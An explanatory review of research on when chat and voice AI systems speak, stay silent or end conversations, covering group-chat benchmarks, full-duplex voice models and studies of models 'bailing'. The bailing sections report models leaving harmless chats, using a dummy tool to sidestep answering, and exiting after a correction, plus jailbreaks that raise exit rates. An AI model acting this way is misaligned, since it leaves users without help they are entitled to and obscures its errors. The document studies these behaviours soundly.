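Patel and colleagues compared this model with a two-part design, in which a small classifier decides whether to speak and a separate Llama model writes the contribution. When silence was correct, the single model stayed silent 96.6% of the time, the classifier 93.2%, and Llama without this training 81.7%. The classifier was about five times as fast and used 0.47 gigabytes of memory instead of 15.47, but the 0.47 evidently excludes the Llama model that writes the contributions.

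These percentages cover only the turns where silence was correct, so a program that always outputs ">" would score 100%. Patel and colleagues don't report how often their models stayed silent when they should have spoken, so the results don't show whether the models learned when to speak or only learned to be quiet.

### Two ways to be wrong

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *When2Speak*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 group conversations, ranging from friendly chat to formal debate. The assistant speaks about twice per conversation on average, and in 86% of those cases nobody has addressed it. From these conversations they made about 217,000 examples, each with up to eight recent messages and the correct decision about whether to speak.

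The researchers first tested models without special training. They instructed each model to output "<" to speak or ">" to stay silent, and told it that silence was right if "the conversation is flowing well without you". Even with this permission, Qwen3-4B spoke on 90% of the turns where it should have been silent, and Llama 3.3 70B on 75%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, never spoke at all.

Nama and colleagues define two rates:

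- **False interruption rate:** the share of turns calling for silence on which the model spoke.
- **Missed intervention rate:** the share of turns calling for a contribution on which the model stayed silent.

They then fine-tuned some models only to decide, with "<" or ">" as their whole output. They trained others to decide and write together, as in DiscussLLM, by producing either ">" or the contribution itself. The models that did both interrupted on less than 1% of the turns that called for silence, but missed 74% to 79% of the turns when they should have spoken.

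Accuracy hides this problem because silence is the right choice on 87% of the test turns. The table applies the published error rates for Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 turns, with 870 where the assistant should stay silent and 130 where it should speak.

| Model | Wrong interruptions (of 870) | Missed contributions (of 130) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 | 130 | 87 |
| Prompt only | 636 | 17 | 35 |
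| Trained to decide and write | 6 | 100 | 89 |
| Trained only to decide | 38 | 68 | 89 |

The two trained versions have the same accuracy, but one speaks up about twice as often as the other when it has something useful to add. Both are only slightly more accurate than a program that never speaks.

Learning to write probably makes a model quieter because silence has one token, while a contribution can start with many different words. Suppose a model gives ">", the silence token, a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% over dozens of opening words, none of them above 10%. Speaking is more likely than silence overall, but software that picks the single most likely token will pick ">". If "<" stood for all contributions, it would get the whole 60% and be picked instead. Nama and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the imbalance between silence and speech in the training data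 can't be the whole reason, since both versions trained on the same mix.

### Choosing between the errors

To make the decision-only Llama speak more often, Nama and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. The model gained a point for a correct decision and lost one for a wrong decision, with an extra penalty for interrupting. In half of the training examples the model should speak, because with the natural mix it ended up always staying silent.

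Missed interventions fell from 52% to 19%, but false interruptions rose from 4% to 23%. Over 1,000 turns, that means 44 more useful contributions and about 159 more false interruptions. Raising the penalty for interrupting didn't clearly reduce false interruptions, and their rate stayed well above the researchers' 10% limit for real use in all versions.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what each error costs, just as the value of a guess on a test depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong interruption costs *a* and a missed contribution costs *b*, the model should speak only when the probability *p* that a contribution is called for is high enough:

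*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Among friends planning a trip, a needless interruption might be four times as bad as a missed tip, so the assistant should speak only when it is more than 80% sure that its message is needed. In a hospital team's chat, missing a dangerous drug interaction could be nine times as bad as interrupting needlessly, which lowers the threshold to 10%.

Software can apply such a threshold to the probability of "<" without retraining the model, and Nama and colleagues recommend trying this next. A developer could then choose between more interruptions and more missed chances to contribute, but the model wouldn't get better at deciding when to speak. Using a larger model barely improved that either. After the same fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama missed slightly fewer chances to contribute than the 8-billion-parameter one but interrupted slightly more.

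An assistant that must answer every message will sometimes reply when it should have stayed quiet. If it is allowed to stay silent, it can also fail to reply when it should have, so someone has to decide how many errors of each kind the group should tolerate.

### When people want to hear from the assistant

In both datasets, the right moment to speak is wherever a language model put it in a script. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead had the people in the conversation choose the moment. Groups of two to four people chatted by text, unscripted, about a research topic or plans for a trip or an event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped them, such as a tip about cheap seafood in Boston. Each person then marked the best place for a message in the transcript and the range of places where it would have been acceptable.

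All the judges chose the same best place for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one place they all found acceptable.

Wang and colleagues gave 15 models these messages and revealed the conversation one turn at a time. At each turn, a model had to decide whether to post the message, and it couldn't undo a post. The models posted before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4% of cases, and after every range had ended in only 1%. When they saw the whole transcript, 92.7% of their choices fell within at least one participant's acceptable range, compared with 50.5% when they saw it turn by turn.

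Part of this haste comes from asking the model at every turn whether to post. A model with just a 5% chance of wrongly saying "yes" each time would have posted too soon in about 74% of cases by turn 26. Outsiders who did the same task were also early 39.7% of the time. Like the models, they didn't know where the conversation was going, whereas the participants judged with hindsight. The average model did slightly worse than the outsiders, but the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose a participant's preferred place to post more often than they did (32.8% against 23.7%).

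The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In 92.8% of their justifications for posting, the models argued only that the message was relevant at that point, and in 0.14% they considered whether a later moment might be better. The test provides less evidence about when to stay silent altogether, because participants rejected a message outright in only 44 of 1,091 judgments.

Models can also be too quiet in real use. *Speak for Me* (2026) examines models that stand in for an absent person at a meeting, whose main failure is "silent abstention". People may not notice when a trip-planning assistant says nothing, but a stand-in that does so has failed at its job. Giving the models more of the transcript didn't solve this, but keeping a structured record of the meeting's state helped.

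### Assistants that can stay quiet

OpenAI released group chats in November 2025, first as a pilot in four countries and soon after worldwide. OpenAI says in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that it taught ChatGPT to decide from the context "when to respond and when to stay quiet". Users could mention ChatGPT by name when they wanted a reply. ChatGPT could also react to a message with an emoji, which acknowledges the message without adding another one to read.

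Since July 9, 2026, nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it made the change to simplify the product and that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. The retirement is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT was bad at staying quiet, though OpenAI's announcements contain no figures showing that it did this well.

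Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat app Slack, makes a similar decision. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, it always answers direct messages, but in a channel it answers unprompted only if it judges that a message warrants a reply. If a channel stops giving it questions or tasks, it stops replying unprompted until someone mentions it. Any member can also tell it to reply only to mentions, so the group can adjust the balance between the two errors.

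OpenClaw is a program that connects a language model to a person's own messaging accounts. OpenClaw's *Groups* explains that, by default, the program runs the model in a group only when someone mentions it. If the owner lifts that restriction, the model can stay silent by outputting NO_REPLY, and the software posts nothing.

The code works only if the model writes it exactly. OpenClaw's *Messages* warns that "NO_REPLY." with a period counts as ordinary text, so the group would see it. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reprints OpenClaw's instructions to its models, which include examples of misuse, such as a real answer with NO_REPLY added at the end. These warnings presumably exist because models had made these mistakes, but neither OpenClaw nor Anthropic gives error rates in its documentation.

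OpenClaw now distinguishes a blank reply from the code NO_REPLY, which it accepts as a deliberate choice to stay silent. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Groups* treated an empty output as silence in groups that allowed it. Now, if an answer is due and the model returns nothing, the software tries to recover an answer and tells the user if it fails.

OpenClaw also offers a mode in which silence is the default. OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* describes how the model treats messages not addressed to it as background and must call a special tool to post. Any other text it writes stays private. If the owner forgets to give the model that tool, it can read every conversation but can't post.

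Whether the chat posts a model's output by default determines what happens when the model doesn't follow the procedure. If the model has to write NO_REPLY to stay silent and gets the code wrong, the group sees an unnecessary message. If it has to call a tool to speak and doesn't, the group won't see what it wrote, which may be a warning they needed.

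## Does continuous voice remove the duty to reply?

In a typed chat, the user ends a turn by pressing "send". Someone speaking has no such button, so most voice assistants use a turn detector, a component that estimates when the speaker has finished. The software then runs the model to generate a reply, just as it does after a typed message.

Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, so they don't need a turn detector. The software doesn't require them to reply or to wait for the user to stop talking. They can therefore show how much unnecessary talk remains when a model is free to stay silent.

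### How a pause becomes a message

The original voice mode in ChatGPT chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did all of this in a single model but still worked in turns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that Advanced Voice Mode relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so a short pause or background noise could make it interrupt.

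The simplest turn detectors use voice activity detection, which detects when speech starts and stops from the volume of the audio. OpenAI's guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* says this is on by default in spoken conversations. With the default setting, half a second of silence ends the turn. Developers can turn detection off, but their program must then signal the end of each turn.

OpenAI also offers a "semantic" detector, which estimates from the user's speech how likely they are to have finished. If someone trails off with "uhhm", it sets a longer time limit, which slows replies. When that limit runs out, the software requests a reply anyway, so this detector, like the other one, can delay a reply but can't determine that none is needed.

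### When "yes" stops the reading

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analyzes video recordings of people in France talking to voice assistants. One of them, Emma, has macular degeneration, can't read without special aids, and had never used a voice assistant before. She pointed a phone at a newspaper and asked ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to read it to her.

As ChatGPT read, Emma encouraged it with "oui", "d'accord" or "voilà". Linguists call such words backchannels, and a human speaker normally talks straight through them. ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence after five of them, and three of those times it commented on what she had said, for example with "exactement!", before it continued. A sixth backchannel, which she whispered, didn't interrupt it. After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she gave no more encouragement for the rest of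 the conversation.

On one occasion, a user said "okay" while ChatGPT was reading aloud to her, and the turn detector stopped the reading. ChatGPT then resumed where it had left off, without commenting on the "okay". The language model's continuation was sensible, which suggests that the turn detector was at fault for the interruption.

In another recording, three people were playing cards, and one of them was asking ChatGPT for the rules. When he asked how many cards each player should get, a friend held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". The players also whispered comments about ChatGPT's advice. They had learned to talk quietly enough that ChatGPT would not respond.

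Rudaz and colleagues present three excerpts in detail, so their study shows how these problems arise but not how often. They also describe the opposite limitation, that the assistants spoke only after detecting speech. Thinking Machines, a company that builds full-duplex models, gives the example of someone asking a turn-based assistant to count their push-ups. The assistant may say "Sure thing!" and then wait for a spoken cue that never comes.

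### Silence in 200-millisecond slices

The model that Thinking Machines introduced in May 2026 replaces the turn detector with a fixed clock. Each step covers a fifth of a second:

1. The software gives the model the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, along with any video or text.
2. The model produces 200 milliseconds of output, which can be speech or silence.
3. Both go into one continuous sequence, and the next step begins.

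The blogger Goedecke explains that the model normally outputs silence while the user speaks, but it can also interrupt or talk at the same time. Because the silences stay in the sequence, the model has a record of how long everyone has been quiet. A turn-based model receives only the messages, so it can't distinguish a two-second pause from a two-minute one.

In a sense, the model has more turns than before, since it must produce output five times a second. As in group chats that use silence tokens, silence is an ordinary output, but the model must choose between silence and speech so often that small error rates add up. If it wrongly started to speak in one 0.2-second slice out of a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt a one-minute silence about 26% of the time.

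Thinking Machines used FD-bench v1.5 to measure how well its new model handles such choices. The benchmark plays recorded audio to a model in four situations: the user interrupts the model, the user gives a backchannel, the user talks to someone else, or there is speech in the background. Only the interruption calls for the model to stop talking and respond. The new model scored 77.8 on average, while six configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba scored between 39.0 and 54.3. It also responded fastest on an earlier version of the test, taking 0.40 seconds compared with 0.57 to 2.14 for the others. Thinking Machines ran and reported these tests itself.

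OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which is also full-duplex. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. According to OpenAI, it waits when a user stops to think and stays quiet if asked to. Husk wanted the older voice mode to stay quiet when he asked for the last word, but its turn detector made the software request another reply every time he said "Bye".

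OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its predecessor in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. But *People Making Conversation* points out that the company's launch announcement doesn't show how often the model makes the right choice at a particular pause. The best independent evidence on this comes from other models.

### What six systems did at a pause

*People Making Conversation* tested voice systems on recordings of casual conversations between two people. It selected 300 moments when one person paused, the other said nothing, and the first continued. Each system received the conversation up to the pause, then heard the pause and what followed in real time. Staying silent counted as correct because the human listener had stayed silent.

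The table shows what the systems did, in percent. The rows don't all add up to 100, partly because PersonaPlex and Moshi sometimes made sounds without words. An extra test ran the semantic detector on 173 of the pauses.

| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (full-duplex) | 39 | 29 | 30 |
| PersonaPlex (full-duplex) | 22 | 34 | 38 |
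| GPT Realtime, 0.3-second detector | 1 | 26 | 72 |
| GPT Realtime, 0.5-second detector | 2 | 17 | 81 |
| GPT Realtime, semantic detector | 5 | 6 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Grok Voice | 0 | 7 | 86 |

Only the two full-duplex models regularly stayed silent. Grok rarely spoke during a pause, but only because its first words came nearly four seconds after the pause began, when the person was usually talking again. With the semantic detector, GPT Realtime typically started six seconds after the pause had ended, so waiting longer mostly delayed the interruption.

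Turn detectors, not the models, triggered the replies in GPT Realtime, Gemini and Grok, so the near-zero figures don't show that the models can't judge a pause. Raising only the detector's setting from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds cut GPT Realtime's interruptions during pauses by about a third.

Nor does Moshi's 39% show good judgment throughout. The researchers also tested 300 moments at which the human listener had replied, and Moshi said nothing at 19% of those. It was therefore quieter where a person had been quiet, but some of its silence was probably just a general tendency to say little. (The human standard is also slightly too strict. When people listened again to 20 of the pauses marked as silent, they heard a backchannel in seven.)

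When the systems did reply, all of them talked for longer than the person had. Grok's typical reply lasted 1.4 times as long, those of GPT Realtime, Gemini and Moshi more than three times as long, and PersonaPlex's nearly eight times as long. Moshi used slightly fewer words than the person but spread them over more time. The researchers found problems with their measurements of full-duplex reply length, so the ratios for Moshi and PersonaPlex are uncertain. Even so, being able to stay silent evidently didn't make the models brief.

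### Speaking up without being asked

A good listener sometimes has to speak without being asked, for example to warn a friend who is about to mix cleaning products that are dangerous together. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested whether full-duplex models do this.

Peng and colleagues wrote 40 short monologues on everyday topics and made ten versions of each, which differed in a single sentence or pause. The speaker asked the model a question in one version, stated something false in another, and described something dangerous they were about to do in a third. The researchers also shortened the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so that the models couldn't simply react to a pause. They then measured how often a model began to speak within four seconds.

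| What the speaker did | Moshi (%) | PersonaPlex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Said something neutral | 7 | 10 |
| Asked the model a question | 15 | 34 |
| Stated a false fact | 8 | 7 |
| Described an imminent danger | 10 | 16 |
| Paused for 1.5 seconds | 12 | 83 |

A false statement made no real difference to whether either model spoke. Peng and colleagues also checked whether the models had come close to speaking, by measuring the probability each model gave to producing a word instead of the padding that fills its silences. In the two seconds after a false statement, this probability was slightly lower than after a neutral one, so the models were no closer to objecting.

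Even when the speaker began by asking to be interrupted if they said anything wrong, both models spoke about as often after neutral sentences as after false ones.

PersonaPlex spoke after 83% of the pauses even though it had no turn detector. It had apparently learned from its training much the same rule that a turn detector follows, which is to talk when the other person stops. MiniCPM-o 4.5, another full-duplex model, followed this rule even more closely. It spoke after 98% of the pauses but almost never while the speaker was talking, whatever they said.

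Peng and colleagues then left ten seconds of silence after the key sentence, which gave the models plenty of time to respond. PersonaPlex spoke in nearly every trial, but only 15% of its replies to a false statement questioned it, and only 7% of its replies to a danger included a warning. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. Most replies carried on with the topic.

Timing therefore explains only part of the models' problem, and a lack of knowledge may explain some of the rest. In *People Making Conversation*, PersonaPlex and Moshi answered simple general-knowledge questions correctly only 16% to 40% of the time, while GPT Realtime did so at least 95% of the time. A model that often gets direct questions wrong is unlikely to notice a false claim made in passing. A more capable full-duplex model might do better, and these results don't show how GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model would perform.

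Two other benchmarks from September 2026 include examples of models choosing well and badly when to speak. In a trial from *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), the model MiniCPM-o spoke up at the right time when someone in a hiring review mentioned a candidate's marriage and pregnancy plans, and it explained why these were inappropriate criteria. In another trial, a recording of a listening exam was playing. Freeze-Omni correctly stayed silent, but Qwen-Omni mistakenly responded, although its response was relevant to the exam.

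*Duplex-MPE* (2026) tests models in conversations with several participants. It allows a short acknowledgment where a model should otherwise be silent, so MiniCPM-o's "Got it" was acceptable. A version of Moshi broke the rule when someone asked a different assistant about a journey and Moshi answered, "From campus to Ninth and Pine takes about fifteen minutes."

### When silence is a breakdown

A full-duplex model may also be silent because it has stopped working properly. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played 40 recorded conversations to Moshi and PersonaPlex for up to an hour each. Both models spoke sensibly at first, but Moshi later fell silent for at least two minutes in all 40 runs, and PersonaPlex did so in 34. These silences began after eight or nine minutes on average. In seven runs of each model, a silence lasted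 five minutes or more.

The models' later output suggests that the two minutes of silence were not polite listening, even though the other person in the recording talks a lot. Every run eventually produced gibberish such as "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven", on average about 13 minutes in. The models also broke down in most of the live conversations in which another language model played the partner.

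Part of the cause is that silence takes up memory. A text chatbot's conversation doesn't grow while nobody is typing, but Moshi and PersonaPlex add an entry to their memory 12.5 times a second, even when they are only listening. The memory holds 3,000 entries, so it is full after four minutes, and each new entry then replaces the oldest.

Kim and colleagues traced the gibberish to the loss of the first entry in the model's memory. They permanently kept one early entry, varied which one, and otherwise let the memory run as usual. None of the 30 runs produced gibberish when they kept the first entry, but every other choice failed in at least one run. They attribute this to training, where each recording began with an empty memory, so the first entry was always present. In a long conversation that entry disappears, which never happened in training. The code for adjusting Moshi supports this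 explanation, although the details of PersonaPlex's training aren't public.

Keeping the first entry and penalizing repetition of recent words eliminated gibberish in all 40 replays of both models without retraining. The number of Moshi runs with long silences fell from 40 to 3, but long silences still occurred in 19 of the PersonaPlex runs. Most of those ended within half a minute of the two-minute mark.

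The repair also includes a rule that gradually makes silence less likely once the model has been quiet for 30 seconds and the user is quiet too. This helps a model that is stuck, but it also brings back some mild pressure to speak, because the software can't distinguish a stuck model from one that has nothing to say.

### Answering someone who hasn't spoken

*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what full-duplex models do when the user has nothing more to say. In each of 40 conversations, the user asked one question, let the model answer, and then stayed silent for 100 seconds.

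One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning meant to teach them to stop for a real interruption but keep talking through a backchannel, such as "uh-huh". Full-duplex models need to learn this too. Before the extra training, Lychee-FD and PersonaPlex each stopped for about half of all backchannels.

The table shows in how many conversations each model started talking again during the silence. The last column gives the share of these new turns, after training, that responded to something the user never said.

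| Model | Resumed before training | Resumed after training | Replies to an imagined user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 1 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 42 |
| PersonaPlex | 4 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 |
| Moshika (a version of Moshi) | 35 of 37 | 40 of 40 | 16 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 2 |

One of the imagined replies was "That's wonderful to hear! You're already off to a great start!" Sometimes a model produced both sides of the conversation, asking for another recipe and then suggesting pasta. Much of the remaining speech was repetition or a continuation of the original answer. No conversation contained only a single "Are you still there?", which might have been reasonable after a long silence. MiniCPM-o and Freeze-Omni never resumed talking, with or without the training.

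Hu and colleagues attribute Lychee-FD's new habit to how the training assigned credit. The reward depended only on whether the model reacted correctly within two seconds of the user's sound, but the training adjusted every choice in the sample, including when to start speaking. If the model wrongly stopped for an "uh-huh" and then stayed quiet, the training would make both the mistake and the harmless silence after it less likely. When Hu and colleagues adjusted only the choices made while the model was speaking, Lychee-FD no longer resumed in any of the 40 conversations. The cause is less certain for PersonaPlex and Moshika, because another group, Kyutai, trained those versions with different rewards.

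Hu and colleagues also developed a training method that avoids the problem by calculating the chance of stopping directly. If the model has *K* opportunities to stop in the two seconds after the user makes a sound, and stops at each with probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the probability that it stops at all is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

where the last factor belongs to the *K*-th opportunity. The training raises *S* after a real interruption and lowers it after a backchannel. For most models, it also includes practice at starting to speak when the user has finished a question and not before. Lychee-FD then stopped for 96% of interruptions, up from 85%, and for only 13% of backchannels, down from about 50%. It stayed quiet throughout all 40 silences, and so did BayLing-Duplex, which had previously talked in every one.

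These models could stay silent both before and after training, so the architecture can't explain why BayLing-Duplex changed. Without fixed turns, the software no longer requires a reply, but a model can still learn to talk when nobody needs it to.

A continuous voice model can also learn the turn-by-turn pattern of chat. In the two sets of tests, MiniCPM-o waited for the user to pause, answered, and then waited again. As a result, it didn't reply when no one had spoken, but it also said nothing when a speaker described a danger and kept talking.

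## What happens when a model may end the conversation?

When a voice model stays silent, the software runs it again a fraction of a second later. A text model that returns an empty reply still receives the user's next message. A model can stop further turns only by ending the conversation, which a few chat products have allowed since 2023.

The developers of these products let models end conversations to limit abuse, avoid embarrassing output or protect the model itself, not to stop it from making things up. But ending the conversation is still an alternative to replying, so these products and the research on them show what models do when they have that option.

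### Bing, Auren and Claude

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat could end a conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two triggers. Sometimes an automated classifier ended the conversation. At other times the model followed its instructions. According to copies that users posted online, these told it to stop responding whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that conversations ended too often, which was probably because Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. Tension is also a poor trigger because a user can create it by pointing out a mistake.

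Auren, a subscription app meant to foster personal growth, runs on Claude and gives it a tool to block users. A block covers all of the user's chats. The model sets how long it lasts, and repeated or very serious offenses lead to longer blocks, up to a permanent ban.

In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end some conversations in its chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as an experiment in model welfare, the idea that a model might have interests that matter morally. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has such interests. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end such conversations when it could.

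Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This limits the harm of a mistaken exit, but it also means that an exit does little to stop a determined abuser.

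Claude's ability to end a conversation seems hard to trigger. A reporter tried to set it off for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude "just kept chatting". Goa (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't tell how typical this result is.

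The tool could have solved Husk's problem with the last word. If a user asks Claude to end a chat, its instructions require it to warn them that this is permanent and wait for them to confirm. The user's confirmation could then be the final message, if Claude called the tool without adding a farewell. But the user could no longer continue the thread, which is a lot to lose for one unanswered "Bye".

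#### The 2026 rule against cruelty

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the rule to extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research, so a user who angrily tells Claude that it invented a source is not breaking it.

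According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), ending the conversation remains the main response to such cruelty on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the new wording doesn't mention banning users, but the general terms of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allow the company to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules.

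### How often do models leave?

Ensign and colleagues ran the main study of what models do with an exit. They call leaving a conversation "bailing", and they offered models three ways to do it:

- **Bail tool:** the model could call a tool if it would "prefer to switch to a new interaction".
- **Bail string:** the model could write SWITCHCONVERSATION for the same purpose.
- **Bail prompt:** after a reply, the software inserted a message announcing a "well-being check" and asked the model to pick one of two symbols, for leaving or continuing. It then deleted the check and the answer.

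None of these exits worked, and each description stated that the model's choice would not affect the current conversation. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't always account for this. In one case it called the tool 13 times, wrote that all its attempts had been unsuccessful, and then produced the story the user had asked for. The study therefore measures how often models choose an exit described as having no effect, and they might use a working one more or less often.

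To get realistic conversations, Ensign and colleagues used two collections of chats between people and OpenAI's models. WildChat has a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing them, and the researchers used a quarter of the English ones. ShareGPT has 95,000 conversations that users published themselves. Running OpenAI's models again on all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers used three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B. Each model read a conversation ending with one of the user's messages, wrote its own reply and had the chance to leave. The researchers repeated this for every user message and counted the conversations in which the model left at least once.

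The share ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection. Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, for two reasons.

The first is that the earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model. To test whether this mattered, Ensign and colleagues showed other models the replies GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given to a set of test prompts, then asked whether they wanted to leave. Models left up to four times as often as they did after their own replies. The researchers have no good explanation for this. GPT-4 often gave the same stock refusal, which seemed to make other models leave, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were varied and had a similar effect.

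The other problem affects the bail prompt. The software presents this well-being check as another user message, so the model sometimes mistook it for part of the user's task. If a user had been asking for translations, the model sometimes treated the check as the next text to translate. If a user asked for a summary but forgot to attach the document, the model correctly asked for it, then took the check to be the document. Of the 8,319 times that Qwen chose to leave a WildChat conversation, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes of this kind.

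The table applies both corrections to the lowest and highest rates.

| Step | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.28 | 32 |
| Divided by 4 for the other model's replies | 0.07 | 8 |
| Minus 22% for mistaken exits | 0.05 | 6.2 |

The paper gives the result as 0.06% to 7%, which is slightly higher, perhaps because it divided by 1.22 instead of subtracting 22%. The difference hardly matters because both corrections are rough. The factor of four is the largest increase the researchers saw, not the typical one, and they measured it on test prompts rather than real conversations. The 22% comes from one model and one method, and the tool and the string seldom produced mistaken exits. The corrected range is best read as a cautious guess, but its ends differ by a factor of more than 100, so how often a model leaves depends mostly on which model it is and how the software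 offers the exit.

#### A test made of reasons to leave

Ensign and colleagues then sorted Qwen's exits by what was happening in the conversation. Many involved harmful requests or abuse. More surprisingly, models sometimes left when a user asked for harmless role-play, gave the model a new name, described a moldy sandwich or requested an image from a model that couldn't make one.

The researchers built BailBench from these categories, a set of 1,630 single messages, and ran each message ten times per method on a wide range of models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight ones. Because 1,460 of the messages are requests for something harmful, these rates don't show how often models would leave ordinary chats. If anything, they show how strong the habit of staying is, since a typical model stayed at least 96% of the time in situations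 the researchers had picked because some model had left in them.

Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B was the exception. On 59 neutral messages, it chose to leave 59% of the time when the well-being check mentioned leaving first, but only 11% when it mentioned continuing first. A larger, closely related model trained on the same data did not show this effect. Ensign and colleagues suspect something went wrong in the smaller model's training.

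### Is leaving just another way to refuse?

A model that refuses a request still writes a reply, and the conversation continues. If models ended conversations only when they would have refused anyway, the option would add little to refusing.

Ensign and colleagues found that in up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Models also refused but stayed when a user asked for help hiding evidence after planting a bomb in a crowded building, apparently because they might still talk the person out of it.

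Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less, as intended, but also made them leave more often. Normally these models left without refusing on 0% to 2% of the BailBench messages. With a jailbreak in the conversation, the rate rose as high as 34%. The rate also rose in versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to suppress refusals, from 3% to as much as 31% with some of the bail methods. However, two of the three altered versions left less often when the researchers used the bail prompt.

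These numbers need some care. When a model uses the tool or the string, it may write nothing else, so there is no reply to check for a refusal. The researchers therefore measured refusals separately, without an exit, and multiplied the two probabilities for each message:

*P*(leaves without refusing) ≈ *P*(doesn't refuse) × *P*(leaves)

This formula assumes that, for a given message, leaving and refusing are unrelated, which is part of what the study set out to examine. If a model refuses a message half the time and would leave in exactly those cases, the true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but the formula multiplies the leaving rate (0.5) by the non-refusal rate (0.5) and gives 25%. The error shrinks as refusals become rare, so the results are most convincing where a jailbreak had removed most refusals.

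A jailbroken model that writes out a harmful answer looks fully compliant, but it sometimes ends the conversation when given that option. If these jailbreak results hold, the text a model writes is a poor guide to what it would do if it had options other than writing.

A control experiment supports this. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, and Qwen used it to avoid answering. Qwen wrote in its reasoning that calling the tool would let it "sidestep the issue" without giving unwanted details. So a model may call an exit tool without anything like a wish to leave, because the call is an acceptable output that isn't an answer. This is a nuisance for someone worried about abuse, but it also hints that models forced to answer will use almost any alternative, though here Qwen was avoiding inappropriate content, not a gap in its knowledge.

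### Leaving after a correction

In one group of cases, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged a mistake that a user had correctly pointed out, then left the conversation. When the researchers asked why, it wrote that ending the conversation "prevents the user from relying on potentially inaccurate information". Ensign and colleagues describe this as the model losing faith in its ability to give accurate information.

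This is the closest the study comes to the problem of invented answers. Qwen produced its explanation after the exit, and the explanation may not reflect the cause, so this may not be a case of a model stopping because it didn't know the answer, as critics of chatbots have long wanted. One version of the explanation included a statement that it didn't want to interact with other users after this, but that statement didn't appear consistently when the researchers sampled the same context again. They don't report how often such exits occurred.

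Even if the explanation is accurate, leaving is usually worse than admitting the error. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the model says 1931. The user replies that the plaque on the bridge gives 1936. The model could do any of the following:

- It could write, "The plaque is a better source than I am. I also gave you the engineer's name, and you should check that too."
- It could apologize and supply a new set of invented details about the bridge.
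- It could leave.

Leaving is better than inventing more details, but the first reply also avoids inventing them and tells the user which other claim to doubt. Leaving retracts nothing, so the engineer's name stays on the screen, and the user can't ask about it in that conversation. This is arguably false closure, since the conversation ends without settling the question.

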